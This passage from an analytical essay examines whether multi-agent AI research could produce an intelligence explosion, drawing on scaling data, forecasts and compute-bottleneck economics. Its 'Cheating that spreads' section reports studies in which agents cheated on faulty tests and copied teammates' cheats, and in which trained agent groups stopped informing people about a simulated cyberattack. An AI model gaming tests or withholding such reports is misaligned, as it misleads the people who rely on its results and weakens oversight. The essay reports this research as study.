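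| Task | One agent | Organisation | One agent, equal output | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 24% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Professional work | 21% | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| Searching for facts | 19% | 28% | 21% | 36% |
| Command-line tasks | 48% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

On the tasks where the organisation beat a single agent, letting the single agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from additional computing rather than cooperation. The organisation's main advantage was speed, because its members worked at the same time. The researchers estimated that it needed about a third of the time the single agent took to write the same amount.

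Other studies disagree about whether teams help. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a team advantage of only 0.015 at equal cost, which could easily be chance, and no advantage when the team had two to three times as much computing. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams produced better programs than a single agent but cost more, and teams whose coordinator waited for its workers took about 3.5 times as long.

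*PACE* (2026) traces some of the disagreement to which tasks researchers choose and how they equalise computing. In one set of question-answering tests, debating agents beat a single agent when each side had 100 tokens for thinking, but the single agent was slightly better with 1,000 tokens or more. The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence for debate, since neither side had enough tokens to finish reasoning.

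Even if cooperation between agents adds only speed, that matters a great deal to an intelligence explosion. A single agent might in principle achieve in three years what a group achieves in one, but the group could use its result to start the next project two years earlier.

### How output grows with numbers

Zarov and colleagues also measured how much code their organisations wrote as they hired more specialists. It rose as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41 overall. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, such as rewriting an existing library, where there is less for additional agents to do. If research followed the same pattern, it would grow like this:

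| Exponent | Output with twice as many agents | Agents needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.24 times | about 1,700 times as many |
| 0.41 | 1.33 times | about 270 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.66 | 1.58 times | about 33 times as many |

The assumed exponent of 0.5 is therefore reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, the largest organisation had only eight specialists, and leaving the chief executive out of the count somewhat understates the exponents.

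Better organisation might raise the exponent. During training, the agent acting as chief executive learned to hire more lead engineers, whose share of hires rose from about 1% to 11% in software-building tasks, and groups reviewed one another's work more often. This is some of the best evidence that agents can develop useful institutions, although people supplied the message board and the role of chief executive.

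A laboratory can also add teams instead of enlarging one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that once a team reaches a certain size, adding members helps less than adding teams. That size varied by task. On one task, two teams of 50 both got perfect scores, while twenty teams of five did no better than separate agents. On another, a single team of 100 did far worse than smaller teams.

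The largest example is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI used several groups of agents, and the successful group had around 10,000 working at once. The work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assume in their estimates, would need more than 80 years to write that much.

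This is clear evidence that a very large group of agents can produce an important result quickly, but it doesn't show that 10,000 were necessary. As Zarov and colleagues point out, nobody tried the problem with one. The model was also stronger than any OpenAI had released, and the agents were not entirely independent. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, moved them between problems, and passed ideas from one group to another.

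### Cheating that spreads

Large groups can be more reliable than their members, but only if the members make different mistakes. If 15 agents each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to use a small trial to estimate how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups, that number stops rising no matter how many agents join.

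Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat and break its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

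Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's records still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In an improvement loop, tests of single agents can therefore make a group seem far more trustworthy than it is. A false result could spread through thousands of agents before anyone noticed, and more agents would not help if they all copied it. A laboratory would then have to use some of its additional labour to check results.

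The problem may be fixable, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%, and when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the tendency to cheat on a new problem disappeared. Rates in ordinary research are also probably lower, because Vaid used only programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass.

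Zarov and colleagues also found that as their organisations of agents trained, the agents kept refusing to join a simulated cyberattack, but the share of trials in which they told people about it fell from 77% to zero. People who supervise a large group of agents may therefore learn less from it as it becomes more capable.

### Evidence that growth compounds

None of these experiments shows that collective growth leads to further growth. Zarov and colleagues' organisations improved because people trained them, and the Navier–Stokes group produced a proof but did not improve the group.

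A laboratory could test for compounding by keeping the model and hardware the same while a large group of agents improves only its own software and organisation. Every month, say, the laboratory would measure how much the group could achieve in a day on new research problems. Monthly gains of 40%, 15% and 5% would suggest that the group was running out of easy improvements. Gains of 20%, 25% and 30% would be strong evidence of compounding, especially if they continued for many months.

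The laboratory should also give the same computing power to agents that can't communicate. If these agents improved just as quickly as the cooperating ones, the growth would be only a labour explosion. If Evans and colleagues are right, the cooperating group would pull ahead, and its lead would grow as its institutions improved.

### Whether it would be Good's explosion

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require a single program, so a group of agents could qualify. But Good compared the machine with one person, which is a low standard for a group. A large company already surpasses any individual at many intellectual activities, yet people do not consider it ultraintelligent. Good also expected the intelligence explosion to leave "the intelligence of man" far behind, so human institutions are a fairer comparison for a society of agents. Ten thousand agents that worked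 like good researchers would be equivalent to a very large laboratory, which would fall short of a singularity. Millions of agents, working many times faster than people and multiplying every few months, might do centuries of human research in a year, which would be much closer to what Good had in mind.

Vinge would have called even this "weak superhumanity", his term for a human-like mind that merely runs very fast. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. If some discoveries need a better mind, no number of copies will make them. Groups of people have made discoveries far beyond what their members could have made alone, which suggests that having more minds can help a good deal, but those members already had human minds.

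In practice, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers would probably set many of them to work on a better model than the one they run on. If they succeeded, the labour explosion would become an intelligence explosion.

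## Whether mature agents would be enough

Even a laboratory with millions of capable AI agents doing research might not set off an intelligence explosion. If agents could do everything a human AI researcher does, at least as well and at no greater cost, progress would almost certainly speed up at first, because the laboratory would have far more research labour. But it would keep speeding up only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, without a growing supply of chips or people from outside. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. They point out that some writers treat the full automation of AI research as enough to produce it, including Good, who thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

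### The AI 2027 forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known modern version of Good's view. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable agents. According to a forum summary, the agents automate most of OpenBrain's research by mid-2027 and make its progress ten times as fast. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and to superintelligence by the end of the year.

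The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since replaced its earlier forecasts with a mathematical model. TYPE III AUDIO (2025), which narrated the group's description of the model, lists its three stages as automating coding, automating research taste (the judgement of which experiments are worth running), and the intelligence explosion. The group defines its milestones mostly by what a company would choose:

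- With an Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would be a mature agent in the relevant sense. The group's dates for these milestones have changed considerably.

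| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, but the median is later |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation comes 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

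The entries for December and April come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Their estimate puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that benchmarks and other metrics had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

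The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if those runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

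Most of these methods forecast when mature agents will arrive, not what they will do afterwards. The three trend extensions leave out any further speed-up from automation. The group also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but the model assumes a software-only explosion. So the forecasts are fairly good evidence that mature agents could come soon, but much weaker evidence that an explosion would follow. A simpler model that Kwa built in February 2026, before METR studied Anthropic, gave a later date, with 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

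### Returns on research

The case for an explosion depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the argument that fully automated research could plausibly make software advance faster and faster even if the hardware stayed the same. "Software" here covers training methods, artificial training data, and better ways for a finished model to use computing power.

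Whether the software loop accelerates by itself depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of progress supplies more than enough extra AI labour for the next round, which therefore comes sooner. In the growth equation this number is λ/β, and it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the loop would accelerate by itself at only about 50%.

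A calculation shows how much depends on where the true value falls in that range. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes two months. That is nearly four times the recent pace, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be a tripling every year. Suppose also that software efficiency can double about 40 times before it reaches physical limits, as Forethought estimates.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year |
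|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 26 |
| 3.6 | all 40, within seven months | none left |

With the central estimate, the laboratory would make more than four years of software progress in the first year and about 16 in the second. With the lowest estimate, progress in the second year would be slower than before automation. Real progress would be less smooth, because training a leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate. If capability keeps rising with efficiency as it has recently, 40 doublings would amount to only about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

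Past returns on research may also be a poor guide, because laboratories have always added researchers and chips together. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Mature agents could multiply the staff very quickly, but the number of chips would stay the same.

### Researchers without more chips

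A laboratory whose chips can run 100 large experiments a month could still run only 100 if it had ten times as many researchers. The extra researchers could help plan each experiment more carefully, drop the least promising ones, and answer some questions with small models. How well this makes up for the lack of extra computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. If that elasticity is below 1, the gain from adding researchers is limited.

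The next table shows research effort relative to today if computing power stays fixed. The calculation assumes economists' standard formula for this, with equal weight on researchers and computing power.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

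Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price. Their two estimates were 2.58 and −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first therefore suggests that extra researchers can replace computing power very well, and the second that they cannot replace it at all.

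The two estimates differ in what they assume researchers need. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing power and a shrinking share on staff. The first estimate assumes that researchers need raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories that spent a larger share on it as its price fell were probably using it to replace staff. The second assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, so laboratories probably spent a larger share on them because they couldn't do without them.

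Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is itself doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote that later paper, which calls their findings on substitution inconclusive.

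The answer could decide whether there is an explosion. In the earlier example, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. If the elasticity is above 1, growth is singular because λ is greater than β. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, that share is 0.385, which is less than β, so growth is not singular. If the elasticity is below 1, growth is singular only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI labour.

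Better agents might still find a way around the shortage of computing power. A researcher who can predict the result of a full-sized training run from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume in their model that this skill stays constant, but a superhuman researcher might be much better at it than people are. This is a reason to expect more from brilliant agents than from a huge number of ordinary ones. But agents also use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents and similar AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Once that share is large, running agents leaves much less computing power for experiments.

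### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the whole loop at once. They multiply three numbers:

return on research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The paper estimates the first, the return on research, at about 1, and the last, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, at about 6.5. The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% or so more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

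They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable benefit for engineers. If researchers are now 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about 9 times as productive. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, and labour is only one of the things that research needs. On these numbers, AI was speeding up its own development in 2026, but not enough to sustain an acceleration.

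But this is an average over 16 points, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. A gain of 3% for each of the first eight points and 15% for each of the last eight would also come to about fourfold, and would put the loop at the threshold now. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is probably rising. Lifland and colleagues extend that rise in one of their forecasts, which predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or December 2027, depending on the starting data. So the same evidence is consistent with a loop that is too weak today but could be strong enough next year.

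### Growth spurts

An acceleration might also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half the computing power, and agents are good at improving only one of them. By the bottleneck formula, overall efficiency can then at most double, and progress stalls until something improves the other process. Some improvements are also limited by hardware. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

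*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is fruit on the low branches, but after that somebody has to reach higher. A fully mature agent could reach as high as any human researcher, so the comparison works best as a warning about today's agents, whose quick early gains may not continue.

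Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. In an extreme case they consider, capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by either that same computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory has 10 units of computing power, improving its algorithms from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. A software-only explosion would then be impossible. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit larger computers because they kept buying larger computers. If they could no longer get more chips, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

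Training data could run short in a similar way. Filtering out bad text probably helps only once, but agents might be able to keep producing new practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Finally, the acceleration might be narrow. Agents could become superb at tasks that a program can score, such as making code faster, without getting much better at tasks that need taste or long experience. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace rests mostly on well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with a narrow acceleration. But progress on tasks a program can score may also lead to progress on the others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. In a separate note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) conclude that the evidence for each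 of these obstacles is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Public discoveries

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should be coming faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records up to August 2026. The results differed greatly by field.

In software security, the acceleration was large. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Mathematics also seemed to be speeding up, although METR found that harder to measure. That part of the study is already out of date, because it lists the Navier–Stokes problem as open.

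Algorithmic progress, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, showed no clear acceleration in the seven long-running records METR examined. In one, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In another, an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with past gains. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year, with almost no credited help from AI.

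METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle, since language models can clearly optimise algorithms. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws and much less on improving chess programs. Some progress may also be secret, because a laboratory has little reason to publish a method that makes its training cheaper, and Anthropic has restricted a public model's ability to help build leading language models. Public records could therefore miss most of what agents contribute to AI research, but they are still some evidence against the idea that agents speed up every kind of research as soon as they become good at it.

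Experts interpret evidence of this kind very differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop on how far AI research could be automated. The participants agreed that AI companies were already using AI to speed up their research, but disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The report warns that new data may not settle the matter, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents write most of the code, someone who thinks research is mostly engineering will see a sign that an explosion is near, while someone who thinks it depends on rare insights will see better tools.

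### Chips, factories and robots

Even if the software feedback loop stalled, an intelligence explosion might still be possible, because AI could also improve the chips it runs on or make more of them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
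| Software | All the work of AI researchers | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | All the research of companies that design chips and the machines that make them | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | about 65% | about 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | about 80% | about 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

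The loops would reinforce one another. Forethought gives about a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90% from all three loops. The percentages are rough and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The chip technology loop consists of design and research, so software agents could do much of it. The historical returns are also encouraging, since doubling the research effort on hardware has led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys, although that effort included equipment as well as thinking. Google already uses AlphaEvolve, which isn't a mature agent, to help design its AI chips. But automating the whole field would be harder than automating AI research. Much of the knowledge passes from experts to apprentices inside chip companies, where AI laboratories can't easily collect it as training data. The work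 is also more varied, and many experiments need a physical factory. So an agent mature enough to run an AI laboratory might not be mature enough to run research at a chip manufacturer.

Mature software agents would not be enough by themselves to fully automate chip production. They could plan a factory, order its equipment and tell the builders what to do next, but people or robots would still have to mine the materials, pour the concrete and repair the machines. As long as people do this work, the number of workers limits how fast the loop can run. To remove that limit, AI would need robots that can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Mature software agents would help to develop those robots. Forethought thinks this loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories.

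Meanwhile, people are producing more chips in the ordinary way. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total in use has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The total can't grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should also slow to about 2.5-fold a year if the sales trend holds. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

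The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If this continues, laboratories will be able to add AI researchers much faster than they can add experiments for them to run, and the elasticity of substitution will matter more every year. Laboratories also have to share the chips with paying customers, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that customer demand seems to be growing much faster than supply.

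Those customers also supply a slower loop, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make the AI better. According to an estimate in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This loop can run on any AI that people will pay for, but it depends on factories and power stations that take years to build. It can also meet local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

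### What would show that the gains compound

Fast progress does not prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes comparing how much each gain in capability raises the productivity of later research with how much harder it makes the next gain. If a better model makes research 20% more productive but the next improvement is 15% harder to find, gains grow from one cycle to the next. If the next improvement is 30% harder, gains shrink, though a laboratory can still make rapid progress by spending more. When gains are growing, progress may look ordinary for several cycles before anyone notices the acceleration. Those gains can also start to shrink later, as the easy ideas run out.

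Burtsev adds that measuring one company may not be enough. Every laboratory could be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it, because each builds on the others' improvements.

The doubled rate of progress at Anthropic does not yet show whether mature agents would be enough for a singularity. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its capability index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Agents were taking over more of the research during that time, and Forethought expects progress to speed up during such a transition even if the feedback loop is weak. Anthropic's spending on computing was also rising about fourfold a year, and a single invention can cause a jump, as reasoning models did.

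A clearer test would be possible once agents did nearly all of the research. It would resemble the test for a group of agents, except that the model could change too. The laboratory would hold its computing power constant, or correct for its growth, and record how many points it gained each year. Shrinking yearly gains would mean that agents had given it only a one-off boost, while growing gains would mean that the acceleration was sustaining itself. Outsiders could begin estimating this sooner if laboratories published how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
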